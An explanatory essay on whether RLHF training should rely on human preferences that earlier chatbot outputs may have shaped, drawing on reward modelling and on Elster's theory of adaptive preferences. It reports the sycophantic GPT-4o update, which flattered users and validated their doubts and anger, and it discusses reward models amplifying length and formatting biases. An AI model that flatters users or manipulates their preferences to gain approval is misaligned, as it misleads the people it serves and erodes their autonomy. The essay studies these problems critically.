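# Should AI be trained on preferences its own outputs have shaped?

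## How human preferences train a model, and how the model's outputs reach them

AI companies train chatbots partly on preference data, which consists of people's judgments about which of two or more model answers is better, or their ratings of single answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score well on a learned prediction of human preferences. When RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, most of the people judging answers had read very little machine-written text, but they have now read a great deal. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone by 2025, and people who judge answers for a living may read them all day. These people may like some features of an answer because earlier models wrote that way. Do preferences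 formed this way still give developers a reason to train on them?

In a hypothetical example, an annotator (a person paid to judge or label texts or model answers) compares two accurate answers to a user's question about how to sleep better. One is a single sentence that recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet bedroom. The other fills most of a screen, with a title, numbered steps for tonight, bullet points for daily habits and a rule of thumb at the end. Nathan Lambert's textbook on the method, the RLHF Book, uses a similar pair to show how much the format of answers has changed since the early language models. The annotator marks the long answer as better, though she would have chosen the short one before she spent the past year reading chatbot answers.

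### From her click to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest form of RLHF in four steps. Annotators rank a chatbot's answers. If several people judged the same answers, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then fits a reward model to the result and uses reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce higher-scoring answers more often. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the annotators' comparisons.

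To collect preferences, developers give a prompt to a model that can already answer questions and sample two or more responses. They want the responses to come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each family of models writes in its own way, and preference data about another family's writing helps less. So annotators mostly read responses from the same family of models that their judgments will train.

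The annotator then compares the two answers. Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale that ran from "A is much better" to "B is much better" and allowed no ties. For training, Anthropic kept only which answer was chosen and which was rejected, not how strong the preference was. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the annotator chooses the one that seems less bad.

Next comes the reward model, a model trained on preference data to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small output layer that produces a single number, the reward, for each answer. To get from comparisons to numbers they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If answer A has reward rA and answer B has reward rB, then the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

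P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding ten points to every answer's reward does not change it. Fitting adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people actually made (technically, to minimize the average of -log P(chosen over rejected)). If a share p of annotators choose A over B, the best-fitting gap, A's reward minus B's, is ln(p/(1 - p)).

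In an invented example, 60% of annotators prefer the bulleted sleep advice to the plain sentence, so the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If a year of reading chatbot answers raises the share to 75%, the gap becomes ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. The formula doesn't account for who the annotators were or what they had read, so the reward model fits the extra 0.69 exactly as it fits the original 0.41.

In the last step, the chatbot answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This alone would push the chatbot towards whatever odd text scores best, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The RLHF Book gives the objective as the average reward minus β times a measure of distance from the starting model (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), so a larger β keeps the model closer to its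 starting point. For the sleep question, suppose the starting model can give only the plain or the bulleted answer, gives each equally often, and is trained with a β of 0.25. At the optimum, the odds of a bulleted answer are exp(gap/β). With the gap at 0.41, the chatbot gives the bulleted answer about 84% of the time, and with the gap at 1.10, about 99% of the time. Real training is much messier, but this example shows how a modest majority among judges can make the model's answers nearly uniform, and how a shift in the judges' taste can remove most of the remaining variety.

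Real preference data show the same tendency as the example. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection that underlies many open reward models. When only one of the two answers had list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.64 under the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers also rewrote answers so that each pair differed mainly in structure, and automated judges scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of cases. The two percentages come from different pairs of answers, so the difference between them cannot be read as pure amplification. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time, less than for any other feature in the study.

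The evidence on length is similar. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings that longer answers appear too often among the chosen ones and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes an open dataset from Nvidia, reports that a chatbot trained against an English reward model came to write substantially longer answers than those the reward model had learned from. The researchers suspect that training exploited a bias towards longer answers in the human comparisons.

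People sometimes prefer the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set built from real votes on Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models. In every pair, the voter chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. None of these figures shows where a preference for structure or length came from. Lists were popular on the web long before chatbots, and they are sometimes easier to use.

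### Ratings from users

Chatbot users, as well as paid annotators, judge a model's answers. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some occasionally show a user two answers side by side and ask which is better. Companies may train on this feedback or use it only to compare versions of a product.

Unlike an annotator comparing answers, a user who gives a thumbs-up rates a single answer and has no instructions about what counts as good. The user also wrote the prompt, often with an opinion in it, so the rating can reward agreement with that opinion. The RLHF Book credits the researcher John Schulman with a related worry, that perhaps the person who writes a prompt should not be the one who judges the answers.

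The best-documented case of training on user ratings is a failed update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company released it. The episode shows that a large company trained a model on everyday user approval and that this changed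 the product within one update, though it does not prove that users' tastes had changed.

OpenAI and Anthropic may both still train models on users' chats. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for its model Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the training material and states that chats may enter training if a user sends feedback through the thumbs buttons or otherwise agrees. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. Neither document gives the amount of this data or the weight a rating carries.

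### What is left for human preferences in 2026

RLHF was once the main method of post-training, the stage that turns a model that merely continues text into a useful assistant. Developers now use other methods as well. For mathematics and programming, they can reward a model for a correct result or for code that passes its tests, without relying on human preferences. They also train on written principles. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes post-training aimed at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Models now do some of the judging alongside humans, though the leading companies do not publish how much each contributes.

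Developers still use human preferences, however. The same system card mentions crowd workers who help to improve the models through "preference selection", and Sharma and colleagues, two of the four at Anthropic, write that human feedback "continues to play a central role". But preferences now settle a different kind of question. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject that developers use them when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. If anything, this makes the annotator's history matter more. If a year of using chatbots had damaged her arithmetic, an answer key would expose the damage, but no answer key could show whether it had changed her taste in headings.

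### Where model output reaches the judge

Older models can influence newer ones without any human in between. For example, OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. This report is about influence that passes through human judgment, and model output can enter that process at three points.

One way a model's outputs affect preference data is through the pair of answers an annotator compares. Models wrote both, so she can only choose among things that models write. If the current model never produces a well-made paragraph of plain prose, the data will contain no votes for one, however honestly she judges. This limits what she can express, although her preference itself may not have changed.

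A model's outputs can also reach an annotator as suggestions on her screen while she works. An annotation tool might show her a model's verdict on the two answers she is comparing, a pre-filled label to confirm, or a machine-written critique of each answer. She then judges the answers with an opinion in front of her from the same kind of system she is supposed to be correcting.

The last, and the hardest to control, is everything she has read before, including the few hundred comparisons she did earlier in the week, emails drafted by her chatbot, and web pages she doesn't know a model wrote. Developers usually treat each comparison as independent of the ones before it. Lambert lists this among the assumptions that fail in practice, since preferences "drift during and after labeling". In his textbook, he leaves open how much repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences. A developer can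 hide a suggestion or add a human-written answer to the pair, but no one can undo the effect of what the annotator has already read.

A *shaped preference* is one the person would not have, or would hold less strongly, if they had never seen the outputs of earlier models. The test is whether the same annotator, comparing the same two sleep answers, would still prefer the bulleted one, and by how much, if she had never seen those outputs. In the running example she would not, so her preference is shaped. A colleague who has always liked lists may have read just as many chatbot answers and chosen the same answer, but his preference is not shaped if the reading made no difference to it.

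The definition covers only what caused the change, not whether it was for the worse. She may simply have discovered that headings help her find the step she needs at two in the morning. The definition also doesn't compare her with someone free of all influence. Without chatbots, she would have been influenced by other things she read, such as magazine articles and colleagues' emails.

Preference data alone cannot show which preferences a model's outputs have shaped. In the earlier invented example, exposure raised support for the bulleted answer from 60% to 75%. If nobody moved the other way, 60 of every 75 votes for bullets would have been cast anyway and 15 would not, so one in five exists only because of exposure. But all 75 records look the same. Some of the 60 may also be shaped, because exposure can turn a slight preference for the list into a strong one, and a developer who keeps only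 "chosen" and "rejected" loses that difference. What a developer should do about the 15 depends on whether people's votes should count as an extension of the developer's own judgment, as evidence, or as an exercise of authority.

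## Why a preference should count in training at all

A company has a reason to train on a click only if the preference behind it has *normative authority*, the standing to give others a reason to act on it. An AI that shapes a preference can undermine this authority only if the preference had it to begin with.

The division into extension, evidence and authority comes from Coyne, who uses "authority" only for annotators who decide as representatives of the public. That is narrower than normative authority in the sense above. Many economists and some philosophers would add that there is a reason to act on a preference because satisfying it is good for the person who has it. These reasons have quite different implications for the annotator who has come to like bulleted answers.

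### Extending the designers' judgment

A company can't read every answer its chatbot might give, so it pays people to judge as the company would. On the extension model, an annotator should ask herself what the designers would choose. If they disagree with her, they have no reason to keep her answer, because her only job was to reproduce their judgment.

Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions for about 40 contractors and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. When hiring, they looked for people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, though they didn't apply the cutoff rigidly. Hiring this way makes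 sense for finding people who will imitate the researchers' judgments, but it is a very poor way to learn what the public thinks. The researchers said explicitly that they were not claiming to be the right source of preferences, and they made no such claim for their contractors or customers.

InstructGPT doesn't fit the model perfectly. The instructions told contractors to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this leaves open whose idea of harm they should apply. Some may have used the company's standard and others their own.

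If the designers would choose the plain sentence about sleep, the annotator's new taste makes her labels a less accurate guide to what they want. They can fix this by retraining or overruling her, whether chatbots or magazines changed her mind. But the designers read chatbot answers all day too. If their taste has shifted with hers, her labels will still match theirs, and comparing the two will reveal no error. The extension model is no use to a company that doubts its own taste, because the model rests on the assumption that the company's taste is what matters.

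Coyne argues that companies have a property interest in how their chatbots talk, and that the extension model keeps responsibility for harm with the people who built the system. For questions of style, he recommends the extension model, perhaps combined with evidence about what customers like. The running example concerns bullet points, which are a question of style, so this model may well be the right one for it.

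### Evidence about facts and evidence about tastes

Under the evidence model, designers should sometimes change the chatbot even when they disagree with the annotator, because she may know something they don't. Coyne separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community believes or likes, and this distinction matters a lot for preferences that the AI's own outputs have shaped.

Whether people find and follow sleep advice more easily when it comes as a list is a factual question. The annotator's choice is some evidence that they do, but it is weaker evidence if she likes lists only because she is used to them. Adding annotators may not help much. The usual argument for trusting a crowd is Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, if each member is more likely right than wrong and their judgments are independent.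 Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, note that these conditions almost never hold in real life, though weaker versions of the theorem exist. Annotators who have all read the same chatbots may share the same mistakes, so each additional annotator gives the developer less evidence.

Exposure to a model's outputs can also make a person's preferences better informed, because someone who has tried to follow hundreds of formatted answers knows things about them that a newcomer doesn't.

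If the developer wants to know what the public likes, and the public has really acquired a taste for lists, then an estimate that leaves out that taste is wrong. Nobody would adjust a survey of musical taste to remove the influence of radio. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives another reason to keep up with change. It reports simulations of people with personal AI assistants, in which an assistant that relies on an outdated model of its user's values can keep the user from adapting to new circumstances. A developer who kept training AI to match the public's tastes in 2021 would be taking a similar risk.

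Shaped preferences cause errors when annotators have read much more machine text than the people they represent. In an invented example, 60% of people who never read chatbot answers prefer the list, as do 70% of ordinary users and 85% of people who read such answers for a living. A developer who wants to know what ordinary users like but asks only professional annotators gets a reward gap of 1.73 under the Bradley-Terry formula, instead of the correct 0.85. Chatbot answers have shaped ordinary users' preferences too, but those preferences cause no error because they are what the developer wants to measure.

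All of this assumes that a click expresses a preference, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that it often doesn't. The paper places annotators' responses on a spectrum, from answers with no opinion behind them, through preferences formed on the spot, to stable preferences. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's tests include asking the same question twice, rewording it and changing the order of the options, but a preference shaped by a model's outputs can pass all of these. For example, an annotator who has come to love lists will choose the list each time, whichever side of the screen it appears on.

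### A mandate to decide

Authority, in Coyne's sense, gives designers a reason to act even if they think the annotators have made a mistake, whereas evidence gives them a reason to believe something. Players should accept a referee's decision, for example, because of who made it.

No annotator has this authority just because she has the job. Coyne suggests that a group of annotators could acquire it. The group must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the designers or their company must probably consent to its authority over them. This consent may be implicit in how they set up the role and word the instructions. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Although annotators answer to the company that pays them, it could still give them authority over it, much as governments create independent agencies to supervise the government.

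One argument for letting people decide how an AI should behave is that they know what is good for them better than experts do. Steingrüber and Baum also examine an argument that doesn't depend on better results. Reasonable people disagree deeply about how an AI should behave, and nobody can settle the disagreement by proving one side right. Whoever sets the rules may therefore be imposing their values on everyone else without justification, and giving those affected a say is meant to provide it.

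They think this argument still needs a lot of support. A chatbot's rules coerce a user only if she can't easily switch to another one. Democratic procedures also rest on values that someone could reject, such as equality among voters. And what everyone can agree on may be too limited to guide a chatbot. The argument is especially weak for bullet points, since a user who dislikes them can ask for prose or try another chatbot. It would be stronger if every company's chatbot learned the same taste from similar annotators, leaving her no alternative.

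Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, built a working version of a representative panel. They started with a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers and the raters' demographics. They drew 145 of the raters by lottery so that the group roughly matched US adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. They then trained small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the panel's preferences alone and tested them against 75 principles that a separate representative panel of Americans had produced. The models trained on the lottery panel's preferences ranked above those trained on all the raters' preferences under all six methods of combining the rankings.

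That is decent evidence that the choice of judges changes how a model behaves. It doesn't show that the panel had authority, which also requires a company to accept its decisions. Companies have experimented with public input, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, concludes that they don't seem to have meaningfully adopted it. Most annotators influence how models behave without a mandate to do so. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares them to judges who interpret vague principles, except that hardly anyone scrutinizes the annotators' decisions.

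So the annotator in the running example probably has no mandate for a chatbot to undermine. If a lottery instead put her on a panel whose decisions the company had promised to follow, she would have a mandate that didn't depend on her being right. A bias that would discredit a witness wouldn't automatically disqualify her, just as people's votes still count after they read campaign leaflets. But the company's product would have influenced the people who are supposed to decide how it behaves. Coyne holds that designers destroy a panel's independence, and therefore its authority, if they select members who agree with them or coach members with worked examples. A year of reading the chatbot's output could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

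The panel of 145 doesn't protect against this. Its quotas didn't cover chatbot use, and even if they had, the panel would still have been as exposed to chatbots, and as influenced by them, as the public.

### When getting what you want is good for you

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well Being* sorts theories of it into hedonist, objective list and desire theories. On a desire theory, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. Economists often work with a similar idea. Chris Heathwood's handbook chapter *Desire-fulfillment theory* describes how welfare economists moved from treating preference satisfaction as a sign of well-being to treating it as well-being itself.

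This gives companies more reason to serve users' preferences than annotators', because an annotator gains nothing when a stranger receives the answer she voted for. But she also uses a chatbot at home. Suppose she asks it how to sleep better and is pleased to get a bulleted list. If the company taught her to like such lists, it is unclear whether giving her one does her any good.

If satisfaction is only a sign of well-being, the answer depends on whether she sleeps better, or at least finds the advice sooner. Shaping her preferences can make that sign less reliable. Ruan (2026) argues more generally in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that an AI system may become very good at satisfying wants it helped create, so people's choices are not always independent evidence of their welfare.

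If well-being consists of satisfied desires, the origin of her taste seems not to matter. Strangely, a company could then improve people's lives by giving them tastes that are easy to satisfy. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's best-known case against this view. It involves a drug that is cheap and easy to get. The drug gives no pleasure, but an addict who stops taking it suffers terribly. An addict with a steady supply satisfies a strong desire every day. If well-being were just the sum of satisfied desires, becoming addicted would make a person better off, which is hard to believe.

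A defender of desire theories can reply that what counts is the kind of life a person wants overall, and most people would rather not be addicts, even if addicts satisfy more desires. By that test, the annotator's taste for lists looks harmless, because she may not mind having acquired it and would not suffer withdrawal if the lists stopped. A taste for flattery would be more worrying, because many people who have it would rather not. The philosopher Jon Elster objected more broadly to using want satisfaction as a standard of justice, arguing that people's circumstances may have produced their wants.

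A company that says it serves users' preferences therefore has to say what it means by "preferences". *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between aligning AI with the preferences people reveal in their choices, the preferences they would ideally have, and their interests. A vote for the bulleted answer most directly records a revealed preference.

### What a preference leaves out

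In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI altogether. They reject what they call the *preferentist* view, that preferences adequately represent human values and that an AI is aligned when it satisfies those preferences.

They object mainly that a preference ranks one option above another and leaves out the reason. One annotator may choose the list because she finds it easier to follow, and another because it looks professional. The two votes are identical, but the reasons behind them have different implications for how a chatbot should write a letter of condolence. On their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values. A person evaluates the options in several respects, weighs those respects against one another if she can, and then chooses. Sometimes she can't weigh them, so she has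 no overall preference, even if the screen makes her pick an answer.

Preferences also change. If a person's preferences change because she has learned something, an AI can aim at what she would want if she were well informed. That standard doesn't help if her preferences have adapted to what is available or have drifted, since the new ones may be no better informed than the old ones. Training an AI to serve whatever she wants now would risk rewarding it for changing what she wants.

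Finally, annotators may be answering the wrong question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most of them saying yes. Those answers may accurately reflect users' immediate enjoyment, but they are a poor guide to what users would think best after considering the law and writers' interests.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that developers should align AI with standards suited to its role, such as being a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. On this view, RLHF already works roughly this way, however its users describe it. An annotator who picks the more helpful answer is judging helpfulness, so her choice is data about that standard. The paper does not object to learning a reward for narrow tasks in which people can readily trade one value off against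 another.

This is a convincing case against treating the annotator's preference as the final target. It doesn't solve the problem of shaping, because her idea of a standard can change too. After a year of reading chatbot answers, she may take "helpful" to mean "well organized." She would apply the new meaning sincerely, and as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, consistency checks alone can't detect that an annotator understands a word differently. The people who negotiate the standards will have read many chatbot answers too.

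*Full-Stack Alignment*, a 2025 sequel by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, addresses this missing history. A list of preferences doesn't show whether someone puts career first out of ambition or because of social pressure. The researchers want AI systems to use richer descriptions of people's values, which would help distinguish changes a person would endorse on reflection from drift or manipulation. They concede that such descriptions are still mostly theoretical.

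### No reason, a weaker reason, or a reason that loses

When people say that a shaped preference "doesn't count", they may mean that it is excluded, as a court throws out the vote of a bribed juror. They may mean that it gets less weight, like the testimony of a witness who has been comparing notes with another witness. Or they may mean that it counts in full but is outweighed, like a vote for the losing side in an election.

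In training, a preference gives *no reason* to follow it if nothing that made it worth consulting remains. For example, designers may have hired someone only to copy their own judgments, and know that she has copied them wrongly. A preference gives a *weaker reason* if the shaping has weakened it as evidence but not made it worthless. Other reasons can also *outweigh* a preference that keeps its full force. Users may really like long lists, but a developer may still choose short answers because people follow them more reliably.

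These possibilities lead to different training data. In the earlier example, with 75 votes for the list and 25 for the plain sentence, suppose the developer could identify the 15 list votes that exist only because of exposure. Counting all votes in full gives a reward gap of 1.10. Counting the 15 at half weight gives 0.99, and deleting them gives 0.88. If other reasons outweigh the preference, the developer can leave the gap at 1.10 and subtract a separate penalty for length. The plain sentence then scores higher if the penalty exceeds 1.10.

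Deleting the 15 votes undoes only about a third of the shift that exposure caused, because without exposure these people would have voted for the plain sentence. To restore the original gap of 0.41, the developer would have to count the 15 votes for the plain sentence instead. That would mean giving authority to preferences these people no longer have, which requires a much stronger claim than that their present preferences have lost authority.

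## Sour grapes and adaptive preferences

In the fable of the fox and the grapes, a hungry fox jumps for a bunch, can't reach it, and walks away saying that the grapes are sour. Suppose the owner of the vine wants to build a fence around it and asks the fox whether he would mind. The fox would honestly say no. The owner could then claim that the fence does the fox no harm, even though the fox lost interest in the grapes only because he couldn't get them.

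Elster used this fable to argue against utilitarianism. Utilitarians hold that the best policy produces the most total well-being, and many measure well-being by how far people get what they want. In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), slightly revised for his book *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should guide a society's choices if limits on their options shaped those wants. He used the term *adaptive preference* for a preference that has adjusted to the options a person has, or believes they have.

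Richard Holton's preface to the 2016 edition sums up Elster's case as two objections. First, if people's wants adapted perfectly to whatever they got, every policy would satisfy them, so telling a government to satisfy wants would give it no guidance. Second, satisfying an adaptive preference does not seem good enough, since the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

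The title chapter of *Sour Grapes* opens with La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends by asking whether the fox's response was better than complaining. It probably was, because if nobody can get him the grapes, he is happier without the craving. But the owner of the vine could have given him some, and the fox's lack of interest is a poor excuse for not doing so.

### Contentment before the Industrial Revolution

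Elster works out the objections by asking whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. He imagines that people in the old rural society were content and didn't want what factories could offer, and that industrialization then raised their incomes but raised their wants faster. They now prefer industrial society to the old one and would like a richer industrial society still more, yet they are more frustrated than before. The invented numbers below fit his assumptions and show the total satisfaction people would get from each society.

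| | Old rural society | Industrial society | Richer industrial society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged by the old wants | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Judged by the new wants | 40 | 60 | 90 |

*Ordinal* utilitarians use only people's rankings of the options. The rural society ranks first under people's old wants and last under their new ones, and ordinal utilitarians have no way to choose between the two rankings. *Cardinal* utilitarians add up amounts of satisfaction. Since satisfaction fell from 100 to 60, they conclude that industrialization made things worse.

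Elster finds this conclusion unacceptable. The people in his example lost some contentment, but they gained autonomy, because their wants no longer simply matched what was on offer. He thinks a large gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss of satisfaction. Otherwise a government could solve social problems by handing out tranquillizers. He accepts that the pursuit of ever more goods becomes an addiction at some point, but he doubts that people had reached that point early in the Industrial Revolution.

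He also admits a gap in the argument. Unrealistic hopes might have caused people's frustration, and a utilitarian could then dismiss it as the product of false beliefs. *The American Soldier*, a study of US troops in the Second World War, found more frustration over promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that frequent promotions had raised hopes too high. Elster suggests instead that soldiers with little chance of promotion had stopped wanting it, and that better chances brought the desire back. The finding fits both explanations, and he leaves readers to judge how much the difficulty matters.

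The example depends heavily on the intuition that autonomy matters apart from satisfaction. A utilitarian who lacks that intuition can accept that the old society was better, even though this sounds strange. But the ordinal utilitarian has a problem even without the intuition, because rankings alone can't settle which society to choose if wants change with circumstances and each set of wants favors a different society.

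### Telling adaptation from its neighbors

Many things can change what a person wants, and most of them don't worry Elster. He therefore compares adaptation with other processes that have similar causes or results.

His best-known test distinguishes adaptation from *learning*. Suppose a farm worker who prefers the countryside moves to a city and comes to prefer city life. He may have learned what cities are like, or he may simply have got used to living in one. If he has only adapted, his old preference will return when he moves back to the countryside, whereas moving back won't by itself make him forget what he has learned. Likewise, if the fox wants the grapes again once he has a ladder, his earlier indifference was adaptive. The ladder would make no difference if he had tasted the grapes and found them sour.

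Elster doesn't treat this reversal test as conclusive. Addiction can also create a preference that survives a return to the old circumstances, and people can lose a learned preference for other reasons, such as further learning. But the distinction still matters for policy. If the farm worker has learned about both ways of life, his new preference is a better guide than his old one because he now knows what he is comparing. If he would prefer whichever place he lived in, his preference gives almost no reason to put him in one rather than the other.

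In *manipulation*, someone else deliberately shapes what a person wants. The political theorist Steven Lukes suggested that getting others to have the desires you want them to have may be the supreme exercise of power. Elster replies that rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but that this doesn't explain why the subjects are content. They adapt, he argues, because constant frustration would be unbearable. He thinks deliberate manipulation is plainly wrong because it violates autonomy, whereas adaptation can happen without a manipulator.

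In *precommitment*, a person restricts her own options because of what she already wants, whereas in adaptation the restriction shapes what she wants. For example, she may marry partly to make it harder to leave on a whim. Over the years, this precommitment can turn into adaptation, and she may still want to stay only because leaving has become so hard.

The book also compares adaptation with addiction. In addiction, consuming something creates a craving for more of it, even when the person has plenty of other options. An addict may go on wanting a drug long after it becomes unavailable, whereas the fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't reach them.

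In *rationalization*, a person changes her beliefs about the situation instead of her evaluation of it. Someone who misses a promotion might tell herself that her bosses fear her ability, which is a false belief about them. Or she might decide that the top job isn't worth having, which is adaptation, a change in what she wants. Taken literally, the fox is rationalizing, because he says something false about the grapes. He would be a cleaner example of adaptation if he knew they were sweet and had stopped liking sweet things.

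The hardest process to separate from adaptation is *character planning*, which means deliberately changing one's desires to fit one's circumstances. Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommended it. After missing the promotion, a person might notice her frustration, decide she wants to care less about rank, and learn to enjoy the free time her present job allows. The fox's desire, by contrast, changes without his noticing, because wanting grapes he can't reach is unpleasant.

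Elster thinks that the results often differ too. Someone planning her character tends to find more to like in what she can have, while someone adapting tends to run down what she can't have. Adaptation also tends to go too far, so that people want even less than they could get. This leads him to propose, tentatively, a formal condition for autonomous preferences. Suppose a person's options change from one set to another. Write xP₁y to mean that she strictly prefers x to y under the first set, and xP₂y to mean the same under the second. Then her preferences violate the condition if, for any two things x and y,

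xP₁y and yP₂x

Under Elster's condition, a person who loses an option may become indifferent between things she used to rank, or start to rank things she was indifferent between, but she may not reverse a strict preference. If the fox liked raspberries better than strawberries, losing the grapes gives him no reason to like strawberries better. In one of Elster's examples, a free man would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he would rather be a guard than be free, and he ranks being a prisoner last. His preference between being a prisoner and being a guard has reversed, though losing his freedom gave him no reason to reverse it.

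This condition detects adaptation that overshoots, but it can miss milder cases. A fox who goes from wanting the grapes to not caring either way meets the condition, whether or not he planned the change. Elster accepts that, in general, only the history of a preference can show how a person came to have it.

### The trouble with character planning

Planning one's character and adapting to one's circumstances both leave a person wanting what she can get. Elster appeals to autonomy to explain why planning is good and adapting is bad. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that autonomy explains the difference but points out that Elster never says what it is. Elster treats autonomy as whatever remains after one removes the desires that bad processes have produced, but one must already know what autonomy requires to identify those processes.

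Colburn finds three ways of distinguishing adaptation from a deliberate change of desires in Elster's work and rejects all of them. Elster calls adaptation a "purely causal process", but a decision to change one's desires has causes and effects too. Elster also says that adaptation happens without the person's awareness, but that can't be enough to make it bad, because people form most of their preferences unconsciously. For example, people want to sleep at the end of the day without having to cultivate that wish, and nobody thinks it threatens their autonomy.

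Colburn examines more closely Elster's remaining suggestion, that a drive shapes the preference in adaptation, while a higher-order desire shapes it in character planning. A higher-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy in terms of the ability to reflect on one's desires and accept them or try to change them. If Elster adopted that definition, he could say that adaptation leaves people with desires they would reject on reflection.

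The philosopher Marilyn Friedman challenges this idea with the case of a wife who has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be the kind of wife who never has such disobedient desires. If higher-order desires take priority, she becomes more autonomous by getting rid of her reluctance. Friedman thinks this is backwards, and it is hard to disagree, because the reluctance may be the one part of the wife's outlook that her upbringing didn't produce. Colburn adds that her wish to be dutiful might itself be adaptive, if her society offers an independent-minded woman few ways to live.

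In his own account, Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge her aims valuable if she reflects on them, and her reflection must be independent. It can't be independent if her commitments are under *covert influence*, which means they have an explanation she can't be aware of, because it would stop being the explanation if she knew about it.

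He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, too briefly for the audience to notice. In the interval, a woman who had no interest in ice cream finds that she wants some. If someone asks her why, she'll probably talk about how nice ice cream is. She can't sincerely say that she wants it because of a hidden advert and go on wanting it for that reason alone. Once she knows about the advert, she must either find another reason for wanting ice cream or treat the desire as an unwelcome craving.

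This explains why an ordinary unconscious desire can be innocent. A person can learn that an empty stomach explains her wish for dinner and still want dinner just as much. The fox, by contrast, thinks he is leaving the grapes because they are sour, and he could hardly go on believing this if he realized that he believes it only because he can't reach them. Colburn concludes that adaptation is always covert and character planning never is, because someone planning her character knows what she is doing and why. She could even ask an expert to change her desires by covert means, as long as she made that decision openly.

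Colburn's account is better than Elster's because it identifies what the Stoic has and the fox lacks. It has limits, which Colburn partly concedes. It will persuade only people who value autonomy and understand it roughly as he does. It also defines adaptation as covert, but some people know they stopped wanting something because they couldn't have it, and they still don't want it. On a broader definition, their preferences are adaptive without being covert.

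### Would she keep it if she knew?

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with a preference that has a covert origin. He suspects that Colburn confuses what caused a preference with what justifies it. He also distinguishes the cause that started a preference from the causes that sustain it.

If the cinema manager confessed to the woman about the hidden picture, she might reflect that the evening is hot and that she likes ice cream, and decide that she still wants some. The picture would still have started her desire, but she would now have a good reason to buy the ice cream, and it would be odd to refuse to sell it to her for the sake of her autonomy.

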